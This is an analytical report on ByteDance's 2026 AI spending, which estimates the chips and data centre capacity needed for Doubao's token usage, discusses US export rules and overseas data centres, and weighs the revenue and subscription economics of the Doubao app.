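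ByteDance rents most of its data centre space. According to unconfirmed reports, it signed an agreement with the operator VNET for 500 megawatts in China, enough for about 310,000 H200s with their servers and cooling. It is also building its own data centre near Datong, in the northern province of Shanxi. In September 2026, Chinese media reported that it was discussing another 5 to 6 gigawatts in Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia. That would more than double the capacity it uses today, and filling the added capacity with AI servers would require more than three million chips.

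ByteDance can't have planned its Ulanqab site for Doubao's 2026 load, which needed a fraction of the site's power, and it couldn't have bought the chips to fill the site. A site that size takes years to build and fill. Space and electricity in China therefore look easier for ByteDance to get than chips, although AI servers need far more power and cooling per cabinet than many older data halls can provide.

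### Data centres abroad

Chinese cloud and internet companies rent around 4 gigawatts of data centre capacity outside China, and SemiAnalysis expects that to double by 2029. ByteDance is the main tenant of a Bridge Data Centres site in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and it works with the operator DayOne in Singapore. It also has projects in Thailand, Brazil and Australia. An older SemiAnalysis article, *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, already described up to 1,000 megawatts of planned capacity in Johor, mostly for Chinese companies.

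Some of ByteDance's other foreign sites have little to do with Doubao. TikTok's American systems run in Oracle data centres in Texas, and ByteDance rents space in Norway and Finland to serve Europe.

US rules applied mainly to where a chip went, not to who used it over the internet, so the sites in Southeast Asia could hold chips that Nvidia may not ship to China. A Malaysian operator could buy Nvidia's latest chips, install them in Johor and rent them to ByteDance. Garcia Herrero writes that Chinese companies dominate this rental market because they need such chips to compete with US companies in training models. According to a ServerNews headline, ByteDance was to gain access to $2.5 billion worth of B200s. Nvidia may not sell the B200, a Blackwell chip, in China at all.

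On 19 November 2026 the US largely closed this route. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer is American. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

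The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it counts for about 15,800 units. The limit is then:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 758 chips

This is 95 servers, which would draw about 1.2 megawatts and process about 0.3 trillion tokens a day at DeepSeek's rate. Garcia Herrero is right that the threshold covers almost any AI data centre. ByteDance can't easily avoid it by spreading work over many small sites, because the rule counts data centres that share work and data as one system.

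Morrison Foerster mentions an exception for commercial recommendation systems but does not give its full terms. The exception could cover the computing used to recommend videos on TikTok, but presumably not the training of a new Doubao model abroad.

The effects had reached lenders by late November. Citing Bloomberg, Faisal (2026) reports in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* that four loans worth $7.8 billion, for data centres in Asia that serve ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, faced delays, extra reviews or a lack of lenders. None of the deals had collapsed. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026), so the rule may yet change. The rule came too late to affect most of ByteDance's spending in 2026.

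### Why Doubao's users in China can't simply use foreign chips

Distance is the smaller obstacle. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Johor, and light travels through optical fibre at roughly 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip takes at least 45 milliseconds. Indirect cable routes and network equipment might increase that to a tenth of a second. Someone asking a simple question would not notice, because the delay occurs once per request and the answer takes several seconds to write.

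Some services are more sensitive to delay. In a voice call, an extra tenth of a second on every exchange makes the pauses slightly awkward. An agent running in Johor that takes 50 steps, each using a tool in China, would lose about five seconds, which hardly matters in a task that takes several minutes. Distance alone would therefore not stop ByteDance from moving a good part of the Doubao load abroad.

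Chinese data law is a much bigger obstacle. Under rules in force since March 2024, a company generally has to pass a government security assessment before sending ordinary personal information about more than a million people abroad within a year. For sensitive information, such as health or financial records, the threshold is 10,000 people. The Doubao app has more than 200 million daily users, many of whom presumably type in details about their health, money and families, so sending their data abroad would exceed both thresholds within a day. Banks and other companies that buy from Volcano Engine have their own reasons to keep customers' data in China.

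ByteDance can still use foreign chips for work that doesn't involve Chinese users' data. It can use them to train models and to serve users outside China, such as CapCut subscribers in Japan who generate Seedance clips. A trained model is a file, so ByteDance can copy it to China and run it there on H20s or Iluvatar chips. The US rule of November 2026 formally removed earlier controls on model weights, which Washington had never enforced.

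Any link between ByteDance's overseas expansion and Doubao usage in China is therefore indirect. More usage in China may persuade ByteDance to train better models abroad, but servers in places like Johor do very little to shorten waits for users in China.

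## How much of the budget usage can explain

ByteDance's 85 billion yuan processor budget would buy about 610,000 H200s at $20,000 each. The other 75 billion yuan would have to cover servers and networking. An H200 calculates as fast as an H800 and reads memory faster, so the earlier estimates in H800s can be used for H200s, though they will be slightly too high.

Serving all 50 trillion tokens a day that were used in December 2025, with enough capacity for the busiest hour, would take about 143,000 chips. They would cost about 20 billion yuan, or 23% of the processor budget. The June 2026 load would take 516,000 chips, or 84% of that budget.

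ByteDance was already serving the December load, so it had the chips for it. The new budget only had to pay for growth, so the share that usage can explain depends on how much growth a planner expected. The table starts from 50 trillion tokens a day and assumes that chips and software stay as efficient as DeepSeek's were in early 2025.

| Tokens per day at the end of 2026 | Growth in the year | Additional chips | Cost | Share of processor budget |
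|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | 2-fold | 143,000 | 20 billion yuan | 23% |
| 180 trillion | 3.6-fold | 373,000 | 52 billion yuan | 61% |
| 250 trillion | 5-fold | 573,000 | 80 billion yuan | 94% |
| 625 trillion | 12.5-fold | 1,650,000 | 229 billion yuan | 270% |

The budget can support at most about 263 trillion tokens a day, the level usage would reach if it doubled every five months. Planning for usage to keep growing at its 2025 rate would have required nearly three times as much money for chips.

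ByteDance's target for June 2026 was 250 to 300 trillion tokens a day, according to the LatePost article *字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型，张一鸣：不蒸馏、别被Coding这种短期热点影响* (陈 and 高, 2026). Reaching that from December's level would have required 573,000 to 717,000 more chips, close to the number the processor budget could buy. This is the best public evidence that expected usage could account for the original plan. But 陈 and 高 don't report when ByteDance set the target. If it was after Seedance 2.0 became popular in February, the target can't have influenced a budget drawn up in December.

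The match also depends on which chips ByteDance bought. It received very few H200s, and if the chips it bought instead did half as much work per yuan, usage of about 157 trillion tokens a day would use up the budget. But if most of the growth up to June came from agents rereading cached text, the extra 130 trillion tokens would need only 55,000 to 86,000 H200s, or 9% to 14% of the processor budget. Actual growth in the first half of 2026 could therefore account for anything from about a tenth of that budget to more than all of it.

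The amount of computing used for video is also very uncertain. Several people close to Volcano Engine told 陈 and 高 that the video and image models, Seedance and Seedream, account for more than half of Doubao's tokens, but the sales figures discussed earlier pointed to a far smaller share. By the billing formula, half of June's load would be about 440 million ten-second clips a day, more than two for every daily user of the Doubao app. If each video token took ten times as much computing as an average token, the June load would need 2.3 million H800s. These would draw about 3.7 gigawatts, over three-quarters of ByteDance's estimated data-centre capacity in China, so either the share or the tenfold assumption must be badly wrong.

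### How far ahead ByteDance has to buy

A company that orders equipment today needs enough for the load on the day the equipment starts work:

load to plan for = load today × 2^(months of waiting ÷ doubling time in months)

If usage doubles every 3.3 months, as it did in 2025, a planner starting from 50 trillion tokens a day would need capacity for 176 trillion after six months and about 620 trillion after a year. If it doubles every five months, the figures are 115 trillion and 264 trillion.

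Chinese builders routinely finish a 100-megawatt data centre, enough for about 62,000 H200s, in under 12 months, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). Projects abroad can take longer. A large site that a developer is building for ByteDance in Brazil should begin operating in the third quarter of 2027, according to *华为芯片接连突破，国产模型四处找货* (虎嗅网, 2026). Chips may be the slowest part, since *京东建十万卡，字节“借”296亿，AI 算力进入「豪赌时刻」* (DoNews, 2026) describes Chinese technology companies booking computing resources several years in advance.

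Much of ByteDance's spending in late 2026 is for computing demand in 2027 or later. This makes it hard to refute the claim that usage explains the budget, because almost any budget fits some combination of usage doubling time and delivery date.

### Why tokens rose 12-fold and planned capex 7%

Daily token use rose 12.5-fold in the year to December 2025, while planned capex rose only from 150 to 160 billion yuan. If usage drives spending, something must explain why planned capex grew so much less than usage.

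Part of the answer is that Doubao's load was still small compared with the budget. The 46 trillion daily tokens added in 2025 would need about 132,000 H800s. Even at the H200's price, these would cost 18 billion yuan, or 12% of that year's planned capex. A company can increase such a small expense many times and offset much of the increase with cuts elsewhere, but not for long. Another 12.5-fold increase in 2026 would have cost more than the entire 160 billion yuan budget.

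More efficient inference also reduced the chips needed per token, but probably not enough to cancel the growth in usage. If ByteDance had achieved the best results from its own research on the whole load, with 1.9 times as many tokens per chip from MegaScale-Infer and 1.7 times from HeteroScale, a 12.5-fold rise in tokens would still have required almost four times as many chips. Neither system was likely to achieve its best result across the whole load.

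Earlier purchases are a stronger explanation. If the South China Morning Post was right that ByteDance spent about 85 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2025, a quarter of that would have bought enough chips for the December load at H200 prices. The rush to order H20s before Washington restricted them probably also moved some spending from 2026 into 2025, making the increase between the two years look smaller. However, the Seedance queues in February suggest that any spare capacity was by then used up or reserved for other work.

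Leasing may also have absorbed some of the growth. ByteDance leases 60% to 70% of its computing power, according to *国产算力 涉过那条河* (孔, 2026). If its leased capacity grew faster than its owned capacity, much of the cost of new usage would appear as rent.

Limited access to the H200 probably also kept the December plan below what ByteDance wanted to spend. But access stayed limited, and the budget rose anyway. Everlyn and colleagues report that ByteDance's rivals Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent $20 billion on capex in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Export rules therefore don't seem to have set a firm limit on spending.

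Earlier purchases and the small size of Doubao's load are enough to make the 7% compatible with usage as a cause. They don't show that usage was the cause, because the budget would look the same if ByteDance had set it without considering tokens.

### Training new models

ByteDance was discussing a model with more than 5 trillion parameters in August 2026, about twice the size of the largest models from Alibaba and Moonshot AI. One person close to Seed told 陈 and 高 it was "like a gamble". The plan was at an early stage, and ByteDance might never release the model.

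The main training run would take about six operations per active parameter for each token, three times as many as inference. If the model used the same share of its parameters per token as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, about 150 billion would be active. 钛媒体's *豆包死磕“10万亿”* reports that Zhu Wenjia, who heads the later stages of model training at ByteDance, cited industry speculation that leading foreign labs train on nearly 200 trillion tokens.

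6 × 150 billion × 200 trillion = 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations

An H800 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. ByteDance's engineers have reached 55.2% of their chips' maximum speed while training one model on a cluster of around 10,000 chips. At 55.2% of the H800's maximum, the run would need about 38,000 H800s for 100 days. At half that speed, it would need 76,000, or an eighth of the chips the original budget could buy.

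Preparing the training data also takes computing. Zhu said that getting 100 trillion tokens of good machine-written training text might require generating 1,000 trillion and discarding the rest. At June's rate, the Doubao models process 1,000 trillion tokens in less than six days, but most of those are input. Generating 1,000 trillion tokens of output at DeepSeek's speed would occupy about 17,000 H800s for a year, or more with a larger model.

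The final run and its data therefore wouldn't use up the budget. Trial runs could add a great deal, especially at ByteDance, which has traditionally had several teams work on the same problem, though Seed's leaders were trying to end that practice in 2026. Training on tasks such as coding adds more, because the model generates many attempts at each one. ByteDance doesn't publish figures for any of this, so training could use anywhere from a small part of the new chips to most of them.

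The 5-trillion-parameter plan also came too late to explain the December budget or the increase in early May. It is relevant to spending in late 2026 and 2027.

### Recommendations, cloud servers and buying ahead

ByteDance's oldest use of AI is choosing which videos and advertisements people see. GMT8 Press' *ByteDance’s Possible $70 Billion AI Capex Plan* lists recommendations, advertising, content moderation, generative AI and cloud services among the uses of the company's AI infrastructure. Recommendation and advertising systems probably take up much of the data-centre capacity that Doubao doesn't use.

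These systems can better explain why the budget is large than why it tripled. Their load depends on how much people watch and how many advertisements ByteDance sells, and ByteDance's revenue grew by only about 30% in the first half of 2026. ByteDance could be replacing its recommendation models with much larger ones, which would need more AI chips, but none of the reports on the budget mentions this.

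Volcano Engine also needs ordinary servers for websites, databases and storage. ByteDance presumably pays for these out of the 75 billion yuan not set aside for AI processors. AI agents increase the need for such servers, so some of that spending is due to AI use.

An expected ban is a separate motive, since it can lead a company to buy chips before it has work for them. The H20 rush in 2025 fits this description, as do the huge orders for RTX PRO 5500 cards shortly before the US tightened its rules in November 2026. Unused chips in warehouses would make stockpiling easy to recognise, but the H200s held in Hong Kong probably weren't ByteDance's. A company short of chips can use early deliveries immediately, so stockpiling mainly changes the year in which the spending appears.

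### Evidence on inference and training

ByteDance has never published how it divides its computing power between inference and training. The nearest thing to evidence is which chips it buys for each. Yicai Global's *ByteDance Is in Talks to Buy Iluvatar AI Chips, Sources Say* reports that ByteDance has separated its suppliers, with Huawei's Ascend chips for training, Cambricon's for some of the more demanding inference and Iluvatar's for answering large numbers of requests online.

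Several of ByteDance's other projects are also for inference. *China's ByteDance Developing New AI Chips Like Those from Nvidia Partner Groq* (Liu and Osawa) describes a ByteDance chip designed to run models cheaply. Qualcomm has also agreed to supply ByteDance with millions of specialized chips for its AI agents, GMT8 Press reports, citing Reuters and Bloomberg. Even if each of these were much slower than an H800, millions of them would be several times the number that Doubao's June load needed. ByteDance evidently expects far more inference than it had in 2026.

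According to 钛媒体, the AI chip ByteDance produced in 2026 fell short of expectations, and engineers had made only limited progress in adapting it to Doubao and Seedance. ByteDance therefore had to keep buying or renting other companies' chips for both.

虎嗅网's *KIMI之殇* (2026) reports that research and inference compete for the same chips at Moonshot AI, which develops Kimi. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said limits on both leased and self-built computing meant the next version of its Hunyuan model would take longer, according to 孔. DeepSeek instead restricted its free users in November 2026, citing limited computing power. None of these companies gives a percentage that could be applied to ByteDance. The split can also change within a day when the same chips are used for both.

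### Did usage force the spending?

One possible explanation for the spending is that growing use of Doubao filled ByteDance's servers and forced the company to buy more. If so, the budget should have risen after usage exceeded expectations and users ran into shortages, and spending plans should have levelled off when growth fell short.

The May increase to more than 200 billion yuan fits the usage explanation fairly well, since it followed the Seedance queues and a quarter in which usage rose slightly above the 2025 trend. Feng's source didn't give usage as a reason, but rising usage could easily be part of the "growing commitment to AI".

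Usage explains the later spending plans poorly. It reached 180 trillion tokens a day in June, 28% to 40% below the target. 陈 and 高 attribute the shortfall to slower growth at Seedance as the short-drama market peaked and the economy changed. Yet in August ByteDance was still considering spending $70 billion in 2026 and was discussing $100 billion for 2027. One industry expert told 孔 in December that capex for 2026 would be about 450 billion yuan, or roughly $67 billion. If that is right, ByteDance nearly tripled its original budget even though usage missed its target.

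Long delivery times partly support the usage explanation, because ByteDance could have been ordering chips for expected usage. If 53% of the 450 billion yuan went to processors, as in the December plan, it would buy about 1.8 million H200s at $20,000 each. Together with the chips already in use, they could serve about 670 trillion tokens a day. Usage would reach that level in April 2027 if it kept growing at the spring 2026 rate. But ByteDance would have had to keep its forecast even after usage in the first half of the year fell well short of forecast.

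The other view is that the spending is a strategic bet, with usage as a later justification. ByteDance wants to be among the world's leading AI companies and will spend the money before the demand exists. If so, the budget should depend on its ambitions and on what competitors do, and ByteDance should not cut it after one disappointing quarter.

It did survive one, and the stated reasons fit too. Bloomberg Law reported that ByteDance's aim with the $70 billion plan is to lead in China and challenge US companies abroad. 金融界's *字节跳动据报数周内推AI智能体 计划最高投入700亿美元* (2026) places the $70 billion at the core of the company's AI strategy. It also reports that Zhang Yiming told the AI teams in November that ByteDance could compete with OpenAI and Anthropic at the frontier, but not before 2029 or 2030. A company only trying to keep up with this year's requests would have little reason to plan that far ahead.

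Financing gives weaker support. 丁 (2026), in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*, reports that ByteDance set out to borrow $20 billion and increased the loan to $29.6 billion because banks offered more. Banks' eagerness to lend has nothing to do with token counts. But the loan is mainly for general corporate purposes, so not all of it has to go to AI.

Tencent is a useful comparison because its spending rose despite a disappointing chatbot. It cut investment in the chatbot, Yuanbao, after the app missed expectations, yet its capex in the third quarter of 2026 was 81.4 billion yuan, more than six times the level of a year earlier, according to 虎嗅网's *日活不低，为什么AI大厂却急眼了？* (2026). However, its office assistant WorkBuddy was using over 100 trillion tokens a day by then, so Tencent did have new demand from another product.

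One weakness of the strategic view is that it would fit almost any increase in spending. It also doesn't explain why so many of ByteDance's known chip deals are for inference. If ByteDance only wanted to train a better model, it would have little use for tens of thousands of Iluvatar processors or millions of Qualcomm chips.

Expected usage can plausibly explain most of the half of the December plan meant for processors, and some of the increase to 200 billion yuan. Strategy is a much better explanation for the rise from there towards 450 billion, since ByteDance went ahead with it after Doubao's growth had slowed. The 2027 budget will be a better test. If Doubao's growth keeps slowing and ByteDance still spends $100 billion, it will be very hard to argue that the budget is based on usage.

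## What ByteDance earns from the usage

Nearly everyone who uses the Doubao app pays nothing for it. Economists define demand as the amount people would buy at each possible price, but usage of a free app shows only the amount at a price of zero. It doesn't show how many users would pay 68 yuan a month, or how many would leave if ByteDance charged even one yuan.

The difference between free and paid use matters less for chips, because ByteDance buys the chips and an answer takes the same chip time whether or not a customer pays for it. Free use can therefore cause real spending as long as ByteDance is willing to serve it. But ByteDance has more control over free use than over what a bank has contracted for. It could shorten the reasoning or limit video calls tomorrow, and it would then need fewer chips.

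### Income and cost per user

The Doubao app took in less than 1 million yuan a day in the first half of 2026, mostly from sales commissions, according to a LatePost article, 高 and 陈 (2026), in *字节豆包日收入不足百万，Seedance毛利率达70%*. The app had more than 200 million daily users:

1 million yuan ÷ 200 million users = 0.005 yuan per user per day

That is half a fen (a fen is a hundredth of a yuan), or less than 2 yuan a year.

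LatePost estimates that Doubao costs tens of millions of yuan a day, or 0.10 to 0.45 yuan per user, which is at least 20 times the income. 高 and 陈 write that text chat accounts for only a few fen of this, while reasoning, image recognition, and voice and video calls cost several times to dozens of times as much. If text chat costs 3 fen per user, that is 6 million yuan a day, so the other features make up at least 70% of the total.

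The earlier estimates of tokens and chips give a somewhat lower cost. They assume that the app uses 15 trillion tokens a day, that each chip serves as many tokens as DeepSeek's did, that the peak is 23% above the average and that a chip costs $2 an hour, or $48 a day:

15 trillion ÷ 428 million × 1.23 × $48 = $2.1 million a day

This is about 14 million yuan, or 0.07 yuan per user. The app therefore loses money on the average user even at the low cost estimate, and neither estimate includes training the models.

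Shopping is unlikely to close the gap soon. People bought about 10 million yuan of goods a day through Doubao, and ByteDance's commission was less than 10%. At that rate, sales would have to grow at least 14-fold to cover even the lower cost. Advertising is also difficult. 第一财经 points out that an advertisement in the middle of an answer spoils the answer.

### What paying customers bring in

Companies provide most of the income. Cheng reports in *ByteDance raises Volcano Engine’s MaaS revenue target on Seedance 2.0 growth* that Volcano Engine's MaaS business earned about 1.5 billion yuan in 2025. At the end of that year, ByteDance's target for 2026 was 10 billion yuan. It then raised the target several times, to 15 billion in April.

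IDC's market figures imply that Volcano Engine earned about 4.8 billion yuan from model services in China in the first half of 2026. That is three times its income for all of 2025, but it would need about 10 billion yuan more in the second half to reach the target, unless sales abroad made up part of the difference.

Much of the growth comes from Seedance. Tan Dai told 张 and 邓 (2026), in *毛利率或达90%，中国第一台大模型印钞机启动了*, that it had brought in more than half of the year's MaaS revenue. LatePost put its sales at over 1 billion yuan a month, enough to roughly offset the Doubao app's computing costs. But Seedance has computing costs of its own. Even if the disputed sales figure is right, 1 billion yuan of monthly sales at the 70% gross margin LatePost gives for Seedance leaves 700 million, or about 23 million a day. That covers only the lower part of LatePost's range for the app's daily computing costs.

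The margin is uncertain too. Several people in the industry told 张 and 邓 it was 90%, while Tan said outsiders had overestimated it. The margin also depends on how quickly ByteDance writes off its chips. Suppose computing for Seedance costs 3 yuan for every 10 yuan of sales, and that this is entirely the cost of chips spread over five years. If the chips are outdated after three years, the cost rises to 5 yuan and the margin falls from 70% to 50%.

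Selling language models seems much less profitable. A manager at ByteDance's Coze told DoNews that selling basic models alone makes no money and can lose it.

In July 2026, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance's AI revenue had reached about $4 billion. *ByteDance merges Lark with Doubao after AI revenue hits US$4B run rate* (Li, 2026) calls this an annualised run rate, which is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. *ByteDance tops China’s AI revenue at $4bn, folds Lark into Doubao* (Stanciuc, 2026) less accurately describes it as what the company "now makes" in a year.

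Annualised revenue can be much higher than a year's actual revenue when sales are growing. Suppose a service earns 100 million yuan in January and its monthly revenue grows by 100 million yuan each month. In July it earns 700 million, so its annualised revenue is 8.4 billion yuan, but it has earned only 2.8 billion since January. If monthly sales then stay flat, it will earn 6.3 billion over the full year.

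The same caution applies to Doubao Work. In November, ByteDance announced that the product's annual recurring revenue from companies had passed 2 billion yuan, 吕 reported. That is about 167 million yuan a month. If sales had risen steadily from zero after the launch on 25 August, Doubao Work would have earned only about 230 million yuan by the announcement. Some of its customers may already have been paying ByteDance for Feishu, since the two products are closely integrated.

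The table converts each figure to a daily amount, at 6.8 yuan to the dollar. The rows overlap, so they can't be added together.

| Income | Reported amount | Kind of figure | Yuan per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao app, first half of 2026 | Under 1 million yuan a day | Estimate of actual income | Under 1 million | 高 and 陈 |
| MaaS, 2025 | About 1.5 billion yuan | Reported income for the year | 4 million | Cheng |
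| MaaS, 2026 | 15 billion yuan | Target | 41 million | Cheng |
| All AI, July 2026 | About $4 billion | Annualised | 75 million | Li |
| Doubao Work, November 2026 | Over 2 billion yuan | Annualised | 5.5 million | 吕 |

In November, EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* still gave $4 billion for ByteDance, against $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic together. The ByteDance figure is probably repeated from July, so it doesn't show that sales had stopped growing.

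AI revenue of 75 million yuan a day may or may not cover the cost of running the models. 虎嗅网 puts the computing cost of all 180 trillion daily tokens at 130 million to 240 million yuan. At $2 an hour, the 420,000 H800s estimated for June would cost 137 million yuan a day, near the bottom of that range. But if most of the recent growth came from agents rereading cached text, 160,000 chips would be enough, costing 52 million yuan a day. ByteDance would then earn more than it spent on inference, before counting the cost of training.

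### Who pays in the meantime

ByteDance's advertising and e-commerce businesses cover the AI costs that revenue from AI customers doesn't. ByteDance's revenue rose about 30% to around $120 billion in the first half of 2026, while net profit fell by a single-digit percentage to about $20 billion, according to figures from The Information cited in 董's *字节跳动上半年营收直追Meta，但受AI投入拖累，利润降至200亿美元*. Douyin was still the largest source of revenue, and over 30% of revenue came from abroad, mostly from TikTok.

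If profit had grown as fast as revenue, it would have been $26 billion to $29 billion. It fell short of that by $6 billion to $9 billion, which is roughly how much costs rose beyond the pace of sales. Not all of these extra costs were for AI, since TikTok was also expanding its online shops in the United States.

The Doubao app accounts for a fairly small part of this. Based on LatePost's cost figure for May, serving the app for six months would cost $0.5 billion to $2.4 billion, or 3% to 12% of the half-year's profit. ByteDance can afford to keep the app free for years if its other businesses hold up.

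Borrowing spreads out the larger cost of chips and data centres. The $29.6 billion loan runs for three years and can be extended to five, according to *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year* (Dina, 2026). ByteDance would initially pay 0.68 percentage points above the benchmark dollar interest rate, down from 0.85 on its previous offshore loan. As of 3 September, the banks had not yet signed. The loan is worth about 200 billion yuan, which equals the minimum capital budget reported in May. However, the low interest rate reflects the banks' confidence in Douyin and TikTok more than Doubao's income.

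### The reported 70% fall in profit

In April 2026, Yicai Global's *ByteDance’s Annual Profit Tumbles Over 70% on TikTok Owner's AI Investment* cited one unnamed source who blamed AI spending for a fall of more than 70% in ByteDance's 2025 profit. The article gives a 2024 profit of $33 billion, so such a fall would leave less than $10 billion.

Most or all of the fall in profit appears to come from accounting. Li Liang, a vice-president of Douyin Group, said the figure followed International Financial Reporting Standards and included changes in preferred stock and option-related costs, according to The Standard's *ByteDance profit plunges over 70pc in 2025 on surging AI spending*. Without those items, profit grew. Under these standards, a company often has to treat investors' preferred shares as a debt at their current value. When the company's value rises, the debt grows and the increase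 counts as a loss, even though no money has left the company.

The Information later put 2025 net profit at $42 billion, up 27%, which supports Li's account. If that figure excludes the share and option costs, those costs took more than $32 billion off the reported profit. AI spending did have some effect, since Li also said the operating margin dipped slightly in the second half of 2025. Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 21)* (2026) reports that he attributed the dip to investment in new businesses and slower e-commerce growth in China.

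Bloomberg's earlier *TikTok Owner ByteDance on Track for $50 Billion Profit in 2025* (2025) gave an even higher estimate, reporting about $40 billion for the first three quarters alone. If the $42 billion figure used the same measure, ByteDance would have earned only about $2 billion in the fourth quarter, so the two figures probably used different measures.

The 70% figure still shaped the debate about charging for Doubao. In June, 第一财经 and 中国企业家's *豆包收费，哪来的底气？* (2026) both used it to explain why ByteDance needed the money. The fall in net margin, from about 21% in 2025 to 16.7% in the first half of 2026, is more reliable evidence of financial pressure.

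### Free use as an investment

ByteDance has good reason to believe that free products can pay off. Its free apps for novels, short dramas and music took users from paid services run by Tencent and others. Doubao grew in a similar way, through links in Douyin and other ByteDance apps, and needed little marketing. ByteDance can also sell other products, such as Doubao Work, to its large free user base later. 虎嗅网 describes the free years as a strategic investment in becoming the place people go for AI, and reports that the share of paying users is not a main target for 2026.

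Showing someone another chapter of a novel costs almost nothing, while every Doubao answer needs computing. The investment case is therefore much stronger for short text chats than for long reasoning or video calls. A large audience also doesn't guarantee income. In May 2026, according to 第一财经, ChatGPT had 988 million monthly users and OpenAI had $24 billion in annualised revenue, while Anthropic had $47 billion with only 36 million Claude users.

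LatePost reports that ByteDance began moving AI resources towards serving companies soon after one of its executives visited Anthropic. In September, TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026) reported that the company was halving a roughly 50-person Doubao team working on general chat. ByteDance seems to have decided that adding free chat users was worth less effort than before.

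### What happened when ByteDance began charging

On 24 June 2026, ByteDance introduced subscriptions at 68, 200 and 500 yuan a month. According to 凤凰网财经's *一年6000块的豆包，凭什么让用户掏钱？* (2026), the 68-yuan plan uses Doubao 2.1 Pro instead of the free version's Turbo model, and allows at least five times as much use of features such as office tasks. The 200-yuan plan allows four times as much use as the 68-yuan plan, and the 500-yuan plan ten times as much. Students can pay 38 yuan for up to six months. ByteDance promised to keep all the existing free features.

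ByteDance hasn't said how many people subscribed. Morgan Stanley estimated annual subscription revenue of $101 million to $1.5 billion, assuming that 0.3% to 3% of monthly users pay, 钛媒体 reports. That is about 660 yuan per subscriber, close to the cheapest plan's annual price of 688 yuan. ByteDance would need 11 million to 48 million subscribers paying 688 yuan each, or 3% to 12% of the app's 382 million monthly users, to cover LatePost's estimate of the app's cost. It would actually need more, because subscribers also use more computing.

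Opponents of charging argue that Doubao's users never expected to pay. 王 (2026), in *别拿3.45亿当底气*, writes that many found the app through Douyin, got it preinstalled on a phone or had a younger relative set it up. They can easily switch to rivals, such as Alibaba's Qwen, that promised to stay free. In an online poll before the launch, 88,000 of 91,000 votes were against paying, although people who feel strongly are more likely to vote in such polls. Baidu tried charging for its chatbot in 2023 and dropped the paid plan in 2025.

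Doubao's monthly users fell by about 6 million, or 1.8%, in May, according to the ranking service AI产品榜. Subscription prices had appeared in Apple's App Store early that month, but nobody could subscribe yet, so these people can't have left because a feature they used had become too expensive. 第一新声's *豆包开始收费，68元到5088元一档* (2026) argues that they were mostly light users who feared later charges or rarely opened the app. If so, their departure reduced token usage very little.

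QuestMobile's figures show no lasting loss of users. 钛媒体 reports that QuestMobile counted a record 382 million Doubao users in June. TechNode gave the same number for May, so the month is uncertain, but the count is well above March's 345 million. It shouldn't be compared with AI产品榜's 330 million for May, because the two services measure differently. For Qwen, for example, AI产品榜 counted 234 million users in May, while QuestMobile counted only 167 million in June.

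Doubao's monthly users rose further by September, but they used the app somewhat less on average. The subscriptions probably didn't cause this drop, since the free features stayed free. Some people may have moved their work to Doubao Work.

Subscriptions may have added to the computing load. One subscriber told 钛媒体 that the paid version searched several sources in parallel, while the free version kept retrying the same source. She also used up her allowance after making a few spreadsheets and had to wait hours for more, so at least some users want more computing than 68 yuan a month buys.

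None of this shows what would happen if ByteDance charged everyone. If, for example, only 3% of users stayed and paid, and each used ten times as many tokens as the average person who left, the app's load would fall by about three-quarters. By the earlier estimates, the app accounts for 8% to 60% of all Doubao tokens, so the total would fall by 6% to 46%. At June's load, ByteDance would need roughly 27,000 to 190,000 fewer H800s.
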